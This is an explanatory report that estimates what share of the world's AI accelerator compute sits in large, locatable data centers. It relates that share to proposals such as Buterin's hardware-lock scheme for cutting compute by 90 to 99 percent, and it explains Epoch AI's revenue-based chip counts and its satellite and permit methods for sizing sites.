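# How much of the world's AI compute sits in large, identifiable data centers

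## Why the share of compute in large data centers matters

AI compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Developers of the largest models get it from specialised chips, which companies install by the tens of thousands in buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling. Because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, sell, deliver and plug in, compute is easier to count than data or know-how, and perhaps easier to restrict. Several proposals for slowing AI in an emergency rely on this, and assume that most of the world's AI chips sit in a small number of large facilities that governments could find and order to stop.

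### The proposal and its premise

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, uses the term *d/acc* for speeding up defensive technologies, such as better vaccines and more secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. Critics from the AI safety community had told him that this would take too long, and that somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down if AI that outperforms people is only a few years away. His first answer was legal liability. If he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular", he would want the ability to "reduce worldwide available compute by ~90-99% for 1-2 years" at a critical moment, so that people could prepare.

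Buterin mentions two ways to build that ability. One is to have owners register their AI hardware and have somebody verify its location. The other is to have manufacturers fit industrial-scale AI hardware with a trusted component that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the three bodies could not keep one machine running without keeping all of them running. If a single body withheld its signature, every machine with the component would stop within about a week. Buterin prefers this to a legal order to shut down because he expects such orders to end up with exemptions, especially for militaries.

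The scheme would exclude consumer hardware. Buterin sees an advantage in targeting 90 to 99 percent rather than 100, because nobody would have to put kill switches in laptops or force harsh measures on small countries. He also calls the scheme a stopgap, since he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

In December 2025, US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers. Buterin replied on X that emergency controls that could cut computing power by 90 to 99 percent would be a better use of effort, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call* (2025). By November 2026 he had more sympathy for opponents of new data centers. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes him as calling a slowdown in compute growth "quite net good", partly because better algorithms will let today's data centers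 do in four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. The two policies depend on different facts, because a moratorium stops new construction and leaves existing chips running, while emergency controls have to reach chips already in use, wherever they are.

Other papers also propose controlling AI development through compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent the training of dangerously powerful systems by restricting access to compute through technical measures, hardware tracing and regulation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute among uses, subject to checks by an independent auditor, and then move some of that compute away from making models more capable.

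Buterin's number depends on an unstated factual premise about how much of the world's AI compute a measure can cover. Let $c$ be the share covered and $r$ the fraction of the covered compute that actually stops, so that the cut is $c \times r$. With perfect compliance, a 90 percent cut requires $c$ to be at least 0.90. If 5 percent of the covered chips keep running, for instance under a military exemption, $c$ has to be almost 0.95. The compute that the measure misses or exempts, including compute in consumer devices, small countries, states that refuse, and unknown sites, can total at most a tenth of the world's compute for a 90 percent cut and a hundredth for a 99 percent cut.

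The proposal therefore works only if industrial-scale hardware holds nearly all AI compute and the measure reaches nearly all of that hardware. Large data centers matter for the second condition. A server full of data center chips in a university basement counts as industrial hardware. A weekly signature would govern it, but an inspector working from a list of large sites would never visit it. The lock can also only go into new hardware. For chips already installed, a pause would probably rely on registers, inspections and orders, which all depend on knowing where the hardware is and who is responsible for it.

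### Hardware terms and units

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI workloads, which consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Nvidia's data center GPUs are the most familiar kind. Others include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. A server is a box that holds several accelerators, often eight, along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A cluster is a group of servers on a network fast enough for them to share one job, such as training a single model. A data center is the building that houses the servers, including its power supply and cooling, and a campus is a set of data center buildings on one site.

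These units do not nest neatly, because a data center can contain several clusters and a cluster can span several buildings on a campus. Any count of large data centers therefore depends on whether one counts each campus once or counts each of its buildings.

Operators usually describe the size of a site in megawatts, but "power" can refer to at least three different quantities. The smallest is chip power, the sum of the chips' thermal design power, which is the most each chip can draw for a sustained period. IT power is the electrical capacity that serves all the computing equipment, including the rest of each server and the network, but not cooling and other overheads. Total facility power includes those overheads as well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of the world's AI hardware, puts the total draw of an AI data center at roughly twice the thermal design power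 of its chips.

A hypothetical site with 100,000 accelerators rated at one kilowatt each would have 100 megawatts of chip power. The whole facility would draw about 200 megawatts, and its IT power would be somewhere between the two. Dividing the 200 megawatts by a world total that counts only chip power would make the site's share look twice as large as it is. This error is easy to make because news reports often give a figure in megawatts without saying whether it covers the chips, all the IT equipment, or the whole facility.

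Counting chips has a different weakness, because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents, or H100e, after Nvidia's H100 GPU. It divides the chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. ("Dense" means that the count excludes the speedup some chips get from skipping zeros, and 8-bit is a compact number format common in AI work.) The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit performance.

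A site's share depends on whether we count chips or compute. If one site held a million TPUv7s and another a million H100s, each would have half of the chips, but the first would have about 70 percent of the compute. The H100e is based on the peak performance listed on a chip's specification sheet. Memory, networking and software determine how much of that peak a real job gets, and an idle chip counts in full. Counting idle chips is arguably right for estimating how much compute a shutdown could remove, since an idle chip left out of the shutdown order could start work the next day. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world had more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, and the stock has grown since.

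That total is based on sales of leading AI chips, so it is narrower than what Buterin calls "worldwide available compute". Taken literally, his phrase would include every laptop, phone and game console, and large data centers would hold a smaller share of that total. The narrower count is more useful here because it covers the hardware that Buterin wants to restrict. "90 percent of AI compute" therefore means 90 percent of AI accelerators, weighted by speed, and doesn't count consumer devices.

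Hyperscalers and neoclouds own much of this hardware. The hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest cloud and internet companies by AI compute. All except Meta rent computing power to other companies, including AI developers. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also have their own AI divisions working on large models, and Google and Meta use AI in their products, for instance to choose which ads people see. According to Epoch AI, it is unclear which of these uses takes the most compute. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The two groups are also each other's customers. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and passes it on to its own clients.

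### Three different shares

"Most of the world's AI compute is concentrated" can mean at least three things. A few companies may own most of it, most of it may be in data centers whose existence, location, operator and approximate capacity outsiders have established from public evidence, or most of it may be in one or a few countries. Each kind of concentration can help with a pause, because someone has to receive the order, inspectors need an address, and a government needs authority over the place or the company. But evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

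Ownership is the easiest to estimate, and the owners are mostly known, because chip vendors report their revenue and analysts follow the big buyers. Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute. Its estimates count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, not the AI developer whose models run on them. They also don't include the country where the chips are located, and a company headquartered in the United States may well have put its chips in data centers abroad. Epoch AI keeps a separate collection of large AI data centers with their locations, but says these sites hold only a minority of the world's AI compute.

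The three shares can differ widely, as in a hypothetical world with four firms (A to D), three countries (X, Y and Z) and ten sites that together hold one million H100e.

| Site | Owner | Country | Stock (thousand H100e) | Located by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | 200 | yes |
| 2 | A | Y | 150 | no |
| 3 | A | X | 100 | no |
| 4 | A | Z | 100 | no |
| 5 | B | X | 150 | no |
| 6 | B | Y | 100 | yes |
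| 7 | B | Z | 50 | no |
| 8 | C | Z | 80 | no |
| 9 | C | X | 20 | no |
| 10 | D | X | 50 | yes |

Firms A and B own 85 percent of the compute. The three sites that outsiders have located hold 35 percent, and 52 percent is in Country X. A newspaper could report any of these figures as the concentration of compute, although they measure different things.

Suppose the goal is to cut the world's compute by 90 percent, or a factor of 10. Orders that A and B obey everywhere would cut it by 85 percent, or a factor of 6.7, so a third firm would have to join. Adding D would bring the cut to exactly 90 percent, and adding C would bring it to 95. If country X can act only within its borders, it can remove at most 52 percent. If it also knows only what is public, it can send inspectors only to sites 1 and 10, which hold 25 percent. A real government could learn more by asking the grid operator or demanding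 a list from the firms. Whether it could also make A switch off its sites in Y and Z depends on law and diplomacy, which the table doesn't cover.

The shares also change for different reasons. If a researcher spots site 2 in a satellite image, the located share rises from 35 to 50 percent even though no chips have moved, because that share depends as much on what outsiders know as on where the hardware is. If A sells site 4 to C, the share held by the two largest firms falls from 85 to 75 percent, while the other two shares stay the same.

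Combining published shares without the table behind them recovers very little. A and B own 85 percent of the world's compute and 52 percent of it is in X, so their sites in X must hold between 37 and 52 percent of the total. (The lower figure is the sum of the two shares minus 100, and the true figure is 45.) Outsiders have located 35 percent of the total, so the compute that A or B owns in X at a known address could be anything from zero to 35 percent. In this example it is 20 percent, all of it at site 1, but only a list of individual sites would show that.

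## How the world stock of AI chips is estimated

Calculating any share of the world's AI compute requires a world total, which adding up known clusters doesn't provide. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) found 460,904 deployed GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) in the clusters it tracks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put sales of H100s and H200s at 4 million by October 2025, excluding China, so the tracked clusters held only about 12 percent of them. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number of chips from chipmakers' revenue. This method also counts chips that were smuggled after they were sold.

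### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter and divides it into compute and networking. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation drops networking, which covers cables and switches, and treats 95 to 99 percent of compute revenue as hardware, since the rest comes from software and cloud services. Epoch AI then splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divides each part by an average price drawn from press reports and analysts. Multiplying each count by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives H100e:

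$$E = \sum_i \frac{R \, h \, s_i}{p_i} \, w_i$$

Here $R$ is compute revenue and $h$ is the hardware fraction. For each chip model $i$, $s_i$ is its share of revenue, $p_i$ its average price and $w_i$ its relative speed.

Nvidia sold three kinds of chip in volume from February to April 2025, which makes that quarter a good example. Sales of the H20, a slowed-down chip for the Chinese market, came to 4.6 billion dollars, or about 13 percent of compute revenue, so total compute revenue was about 35 billion. Nvidia said that Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, made up nearly 70 percent. The remaining 17 percent or so came from the H100 and H200. If 97 percent of compute revenue is hardware, there are about 34 billion dollars to divide among the chips. The prices below are midpoints (geometric means) of Epoch AI's ranges, and the speeds follow from Nvidia's specifications.

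| Chip | Revenue (billion dollars) | Average price (dollars) | Chips | Speed (H100 = 1) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | 23.8 | 37,200 | 640,000 | 2.5 | 1,600,000 |
| H100 and H200 | 5.8 | 25,600 | 225,000 | 1 | 225,000 |
| H20 | 4.4 | 11,400 | 387,000 | 0.15 | 58,000 |
| Total | 34.0 | | 1,250,000 | | 1,880,000 |

The H20 accounts for almost a third of the chips but 3 percent of the compute. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price of Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's range is 33,000 to 42,000 dollars, which puts the quarter's total at 2.1 million H100e with the lowest price and 1.7 million with the highest.

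Several inputs are uncertain, so for chips such as AMD's and Google's, a Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing a random value for every input from its plausible range. The middle 90 percent of the results form the 90 percent interval. Most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database run from about two thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

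Epoch AI's model can be checked against Huang's statement that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so his 6 million means 3 million chips in the usual sense. The model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its Hopper figure is slightly higher than Huang's and its Blackwell figure is about 15 percent lower. In H100e, its total is only about 7 percent below his.

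### Chipmakers that disclose less

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has. It buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, about $12 billion in 2025, and divides that by an estimated price per chip. For the TPUv7, Epoch AI starts with a production cost of $4,600 to $5,500 and adds Broadcom's profit margin of roughly 60 percent, which gives a price of about $12,000. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean about 50 percent more chips for the same money.

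Such an estimate can be far off, as it was for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026 Epoch AI put the stock at 2.5 million chips, based mainly on two large campuses that Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's speed, so the error was about 0.7 million H100e, or 5 percent of the world total at the time. The effect on estimated concentration was much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the two campuses had about a million Trainium2 chips online at the end of 2025, so Amazon's figure raises their share of the Trainium2 stock from roughly 40 percent to more than 70 percent.

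For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates to get about 800,000 chips in 2025, or 530,000 H100e (interval 450,000 to 620,000). The US Commerce Department's figure was lower, at 200,000 chips, possibly because it counted only those made entirely in China. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, sold around 110,000 chips in 2025, each about a quarter as fast as an H100. AMD reports its AI chips together with its ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI relies mainly on the company's statement that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024.

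Epoch AI doesn't track Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi line, or chips from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. It thinks these together make up less than 10 percent of the world's AI compute, partly because people in the industry would have noticed anything bigger. Even that much is a concern for a 90 percent cut, which can miss at most a tenth of the total. Some of it is presumably easy to reach, though, because an order to Meta or Microsoft would cover the company's own chips along with its Nvidia GPUs.

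### The total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the January 2026 total of more than 15 million H100e, based in part on Nvidia data that ended in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by the end of June 2025, about 16 million by the end of September, and about 20 million by the end of the year.

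The database has grown since and was last updated on 24 November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 8-bit compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, and a Russian news report on the same finding, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives the year as the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100e at the end of June 2026. If the trend held for another quarter, the stock would reach around 40 million by the end of September. This last figure is an extrapolation, but Google's chips alone support a good part of it. Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second.

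The estimate of 31 million could be off by about 15 percent, which gives a range of 26 to 36 million. This assumes that the Nvidia part may be off by 15 percent, the size of the Blackwell gap, and every other designer's part by 50 percent. It also assumes that the errors are independent and that each designer has about the share it had in recent sales. The range excludes untracked chips, which would add to the total.

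Voronoi's *Ranked* breaks down the sales of the fourth quarter of 2025 for the five largest designers.

| Designer | H100e sold, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Nvidia's share of the accumulated stock is probably similar. Blackwell chips made up half of the stock's peak compute in mid-2026, and the 4.3 million Hopper chips in Epoch AI's model add about 14 percent. Together they account for about 64 percent, not counting Nvidia's older chips and the ones it made for China.

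Growth figures for AI compute can refer to the stock or to new sales. The stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while Epoch AI had earlier estimated its growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year. New sales, measured as the compute chipmakers sell each quarter, grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown but says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recognised no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by July.

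Spending growth makes the sales trend more believable. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that a dollar buys 49 percent more chip performance each year. For compute sales to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips would therefore have to grow by nearly 70 percent a year, and the hyperscalers' capital spending has been growing at about that rate.

At 2.6-fold annual growth, about 62 percent of the mid-2026 stock was less than a year old. A register that listed every chip in June 2025 and was never updated would have covered at most 38 percent of the stock a year later. Fast growth would help hardware locks of the kind Buterin proposes reach most of the stock sooner. If every new accelerator had a lock from some date on and the stock kept growing at this pace, locked chips would make up 62 percent of it after one year and 90 percent after about two years and five months. If growth slowed,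 reaching those shares would take longer.

### Which chips belong in the total

Epoch AI tries to count chips at delivery, when they are ready for installation, so its count includes some that aren't running yet. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. However, Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker takes the chips, before any cloud company has them. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then, but only 12 million were if the lag is two quarters.

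When outsiders count the chips running at a large site and divide by all chips sold, they understate the site's share of running compute. The two Colossus data centers in Memphis, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, held about 550,000 H100e at that time. That was 2.8 percent of the compute sold but 4.6 percent of the compute running, assuming the longer lag.

Epoch AI's total leaves out chips that Nvidia has made but not delivered, yet it includes TPUs that Broadcom has manufactured, so it mixes chips at slightly different stages on the way to a data center. When sales are growing this fast, a delay of a few weeks can shift many chips from one quarter to the next, but it affects the accumulated total much less.

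Epoch AI makes no deduction for retired chips either, although it puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. This omission has little effect for now. The stock tripled in 2025, so it was about 7 million H100e at the end of 2024. If it grew by a factor of 3.3 in 2024, it was about 2 million at the end of 2023. Even if every chip from 2023 and earlier had stopped working by mid-2026, the total would fall only from 31 million to 29 million. Chips sold before 2022, which the Nvidia count leaves out, would partly offset that reduction. Resold chips stay in the world's stock but may move from a large site to a small one.

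Epoch AI doesn't count the AI chips in cars. A car computer that performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations per second has about 5 percent of an H100's speed. Ten million cars with such a computer would add 0.5 million H100e, less than 2 percent of the mid-2026 stock.

Counting consumer graphics cards could change the estimate much more. Epoch AI treats them as minor because data center products have brought in close to 90 percent of Nvidia's revenue in recent years. But revenue is a poor measure of computing power here, since gaming cards are cheap for their rated speed. The RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, launched at about 1,600 dollars and has a third of the 8-bit speed of an H100, which cost around 25,000 dollars.

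A rough estimate of the installed base depends on assumptions about the number of graphics cards in use and their average speed. If 150 million cards with circuits for AI arithmetic are in use, and the average card has 7 percent of an H100's speed, they add up to about 10 million H100e. With 100 million cards at 5 percent, the total would be 5 million, and with 200 million at 10 percent, it would be 20 million.

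Suppose that large data centers hold 60 percent of the 31 million H100e in accelerators. Counting another 10 million in graphics cards would lower their share to 45 percent, or to 52 or 36 percent using the low or high estimate for the cards. Switching off every data center accelerator in the world would then remove only about three quarters of all compute, so Buterin's 90 percent is out of reach without touching home computers if the baseline includes them. In practice the cards matter less than this suggests, because their limited memory and home internet connections make it hard to combine them to train a large model, though many can run a small one.

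### What the choice of measure changes

Peak 8-bit speed is only one way to compare chips. Using 16-bit speed instead would rarely change the result, because most chips run about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8. Comparing chips by memory would change it more. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, yet both count as one H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the H100e despite such differences, for lack of a better measure.

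The next table compares three measures, each with the H100 set to 1. Figures for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, come from the makers' specifications, and prices come from Epoch AI.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GB200 (per GPU) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Trainium2 | 0.66 | 0.9 | 0.16 |

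Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024, according to analysts cited by Reuters. These chips are equivalent to 150,000 H100s in computing speed, but 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. Computing speed is the better measure for training, while running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory.

Google's and Amazon's own chips make up a smaller share of the stock in dollars than in compute, because the two companies get them so cheaply. A TPUv7 site and a GB200 site with a million H100e each would have equal compute, but the TPU site would have only a little over a third of the chip value. If large sites hold more than their share of such custom chips, as the two Trainium2 campuses suggest, a count in dollars understates those sites' share of compute.

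Estimates based on power can also go wrong by mixing facility power with chip power. OpenAI reported 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Dividing that by the chip power in Epoch AI's January 2026 database, a little over 10 gigawatts, would give OpenAI 19 percent of the world total. Doubling the chip power to allow for overheads lowers the share to about 9 percent. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's capacity into 1.7 million H100e, which is 11 percent of the 15 million total. Even a consistent count in megawatts overstates the share of compute at sites with older hardware, because newer chips do more work per watt.

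In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative measure, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model performs long, multi-step tasks. It assumes each request starts with 262,000 tokens (pieces of words) of earlier text already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones, so the result depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and Blackwell chips accounted for 73 percent of it, compared with 50 percent of peak 8-bit compute. In a test with the language model Kimi K3, however, a GB300, the upgraded version of Nvidia's GB200, reached only about half of its calculated throughput.

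Whether the index raises the share of large sites depends on where the newest chips are. If large sites held 60 percent of the Blackwell chips and 40 percent of everything else, they would have 50 percent of peak compute and 55 percent of the index. That is a modest shift compared with the effect of deciding which chips to count. Take a group of large sites that ran 10 million H100e in mid-2026, an invented number:

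| World total used | Million H100e | Share of the large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Running chips, with a two-quarter lag | 20 | 50% |
| All tracked chips sold | 31 | 32% |
| The same, if untracked chips are 10% of the total | 34 | 29% |
| The same, plus 10 million H100e of graphics cards | 44 | 23% |

Counting only running chips in the world stock raises the share held in large data centers, while including graphics cards lowers it. Estimates of individual sites usually refer to installed hardware, so the fairest comparison is with the running stock. For a pause of one or two years, the compute sold is the better baseline, because owners could install chips still in boxes well before the pause ended.

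## What makes a data center large and identifiable

"Large" and "identifiable" have no agreed definitions, so researchers estimating the share of AI compute in such data centers first have to decide how large a site must be and what outsiders need to know about it. These choices can change which sites count.

### How large is large

Researchers use very different minimum sizes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* sets the minimum for a hyperscale data center at 50 to 100 megawatts, partly because smaller ones are harder to recognise from space. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, include anything in the tens of megawatts, and the 403 US facilities they found have a median capacity of 36 megawatts, including cooling. Epoch AI's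 *Inclusion* sets a much lower minimum for its list of GPU clusters, the equivalent of 1,000 H100s for a cluster built after 2024. Six racks of Nvidia's GB200, with 72 GPUs each, would meet that minimum and need less than one megawatt.

The ranking of the biggest sites also depends on the unit. Epoch AI gives these figures for the five largest it knows of:

| Site | IT power (MW) | Compute (thousand H100e) | H100e per MW |
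|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,180 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818 | 790 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019 | 1,240 |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | 770 | 1,140 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle is second by power but third by compute, because Amazon's chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt. It might come first by number of chips, since its compute is equivalent to about 1.2 million Trainium2s, while that of Colossus 2 is equivalent to about 590,000 Blackwell GPUs. Most estimates start from power because outsiders can observe it more easily than compute. Land area is a worse guide to size than power, compute or number of chips. The first Colossus data center has a capacity of 300 megawatts and covers 0.39 square kilometres. Abilene has about four times the power but covers 3.5 square kilometres by Epoch AI's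 measurement, about nine times the land.

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. In mid-2024 the leading data centers had 100,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times that. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### Where one site ends and the next begins

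Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they stand near each other, run AI hardware, and share either a hardware owner or a facility operator. It has no hard limit on distance, but its rule of thumb is less than 10 kilometres. The buildings don't need a network connection between them.

Under this rule, the eight buildings at Abilene, with 103 megawatts of IT power each, count as a single site of 824 megawatts. A register of sites above 200 megawatts would therefore include the whole campus, even though no single building there is that large. The Google and Meta data centers across the street from each other in New Albany, Ohio, would count as two sites because of the condition about owners and operators. The rule is less clear for a company with three buildings in a row, each 8 kilometres from the next, because the two at the ends are 16 kilometres apart.

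Other lists draw wider or narrower boundaries. The research firm SemiAnalysis groups several Google campuses in and around Omaha, including those in Council Bluffs, Iowa, into one cluster, and does the same around Columbus, Ohio. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that this puts the two Google clusters at the top of the ranking, although no Google site is among Epoch AI's five largest. Grouping campuses is useful for estimating how much compute a company could combine to train one model, but an inspector would have to visit each campus separately. By contrast, Data Center Map's *About our Data* describes a commercial directory in which a "facility" can be a single room in a building with several operators.

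### Five things an outsider may know

Knowing about a data center can mean knowing that it exists, where it is, who runs it, how much compute it holds, or who uses that compute. Outsiders often know only some of these things.

| What outsiders know | Main evidence | Common obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | News, announcements, grid operators' reports | Small or leased sites attract little attention |
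| Where it is | Satellite images, permits | Many authorities don't put permits online |
| Who runs it | Permits, company statements | The chips and the building may have different owners |
| How much compute it holds | Cooling equipment, power, disclosed chip counts | The chips are indoors |
| Who uses it | Company statements, news | Rental contracts are often secret |

For a site to count as identifiable, the first four are enough, because the operator can switch off the chips whoever is renting them.

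Researchers usually learn of a data center from the news, then locate it in satellite images. Epoch AI learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Its researchers already knew to search Madison County, where satellite images showed a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, but a search for one site can turn up others, as when Epoch AI came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus.

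Cooling units, backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. The cooling units stand around the building or on its roof and look like boxes with fans on top. The generators, usually diesel, form neat rows along the walls and have no fans. The substation, which converts high-voltage power from the grid, often looks like a grey slab covered in metal boxes and cables, but in China and the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

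Cooling is the hardest of the three to hide. A GB200 rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for an ordinary rack, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans inside the building can't remove that much heat, so liquid carries it to large machines outdoors. Analysts need images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less to recognise most of this equipment, and about 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a chiller.

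Permits often show who operates a data center and what they plan to build. US data centers normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators and gas turbines because these pollute the air. The application may contain the address, the owner's name, blueprints, and the number and size of the generators. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, but a growing number of the largest AI data centers install much less. Building permits and similar filings add dates. For example, a Texas state filing for the Abilene site gave the scheduled completion date for fitting out a building.

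Companies also publish capacities and chip counts, but their statements need checking. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists examined a satellite image from earlier that month and found that even the foundations were unfinished. The steel was at best nearing completion in August.

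Judging by the records for 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, a data center's user is harder to identify than its chip owner or location. All 96 sites have a country and a compute estimate, 86 have a named chip owner, 82 have a street address, and 71 have a named user. Epoch AI labels each name as confident, likely or speculative. Its *Google Omaha* entry, for example, lists Google as the owner and Google DeepMind as only a speculative user. The counts cover sites that somebody has already found, which hold an estimated 45 percent of the world's AI compute, so they probably overstate what outsiders know about data centers in general.

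### From cooling fans to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's first formula converts cooling equipment into power:

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n \, q}{k}, \qquad P_{\text{facility}} = P_{\text{IT}} \times \text{PUE}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cooling units and $q$ is the heat that each can remove. The cooling overhead $k$ is slightly above 1 because the units also remove heat from lights and power supplies. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is here the ratio of total facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies unless it has better information.

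A statistical model of hundreds of cooling products estimates $q$ from features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers implies 212 megawatts. Since $k$ must be between 1 and the PUE of 1.2, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 megawatts.

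The second pair of formulas converts IT power into chips and compute:

$$N = \frac{P_{\text{IT}}}{p \times 1.74}, \qquad \text{H100e} = N \times \frac{f}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $p$ is the rated power of one chip, and $f$ is its dense 8-bit operations per second. The factor 1.74 accounts for the rest of the server, the network and other IT equipment. It comes from the GB200 rack's specifications, and Epoch AI calculates separate server overheads for other Nvidia chips.

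Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, is a good test of power estimates because outsiders have unusually many sources on it. Air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each line the buildings. Six estimates, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models, put the total power of each building at 139 to 190 megawatts. Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts, which, divided by a PUE of 1.4, gives 105 megawatts of IT power. Crusoe, the campus's developer, had reported a close figure of 103 megawatts.

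Each Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack can draw about 1.2 kilowatts, or 2.09 kilowatts with its share of the other equipment, so a building's 103 megawatts can support about 49,300 GPUs. Each GPU performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 2.53 H100e, which gives about 125,000 H100e per building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000, which corresponds to 50,400 GPUs, or exactly 700 full racks. The engineer Glenn Lockwood lists a planned maximum of 50,000 GPUs per building. Epoch AI's total for all eight buildings is 1.02 million H100e. Using the lowest and highest of the six power estimates instead would give between 0.96 and 1.31 million.

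In September 2026 Oracle said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts in total, or 103 megawatts each on average, had been handed over to the customer. This is good evidence for the power figure but a weak test of the cooling model, because Crusoe had already published the same number. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings, which account for a quarter of the site's estimated compute. Epoch AI assumes they have been running since 1 November, because Building 3 took about seven months to start operating from a similar stage of construction.

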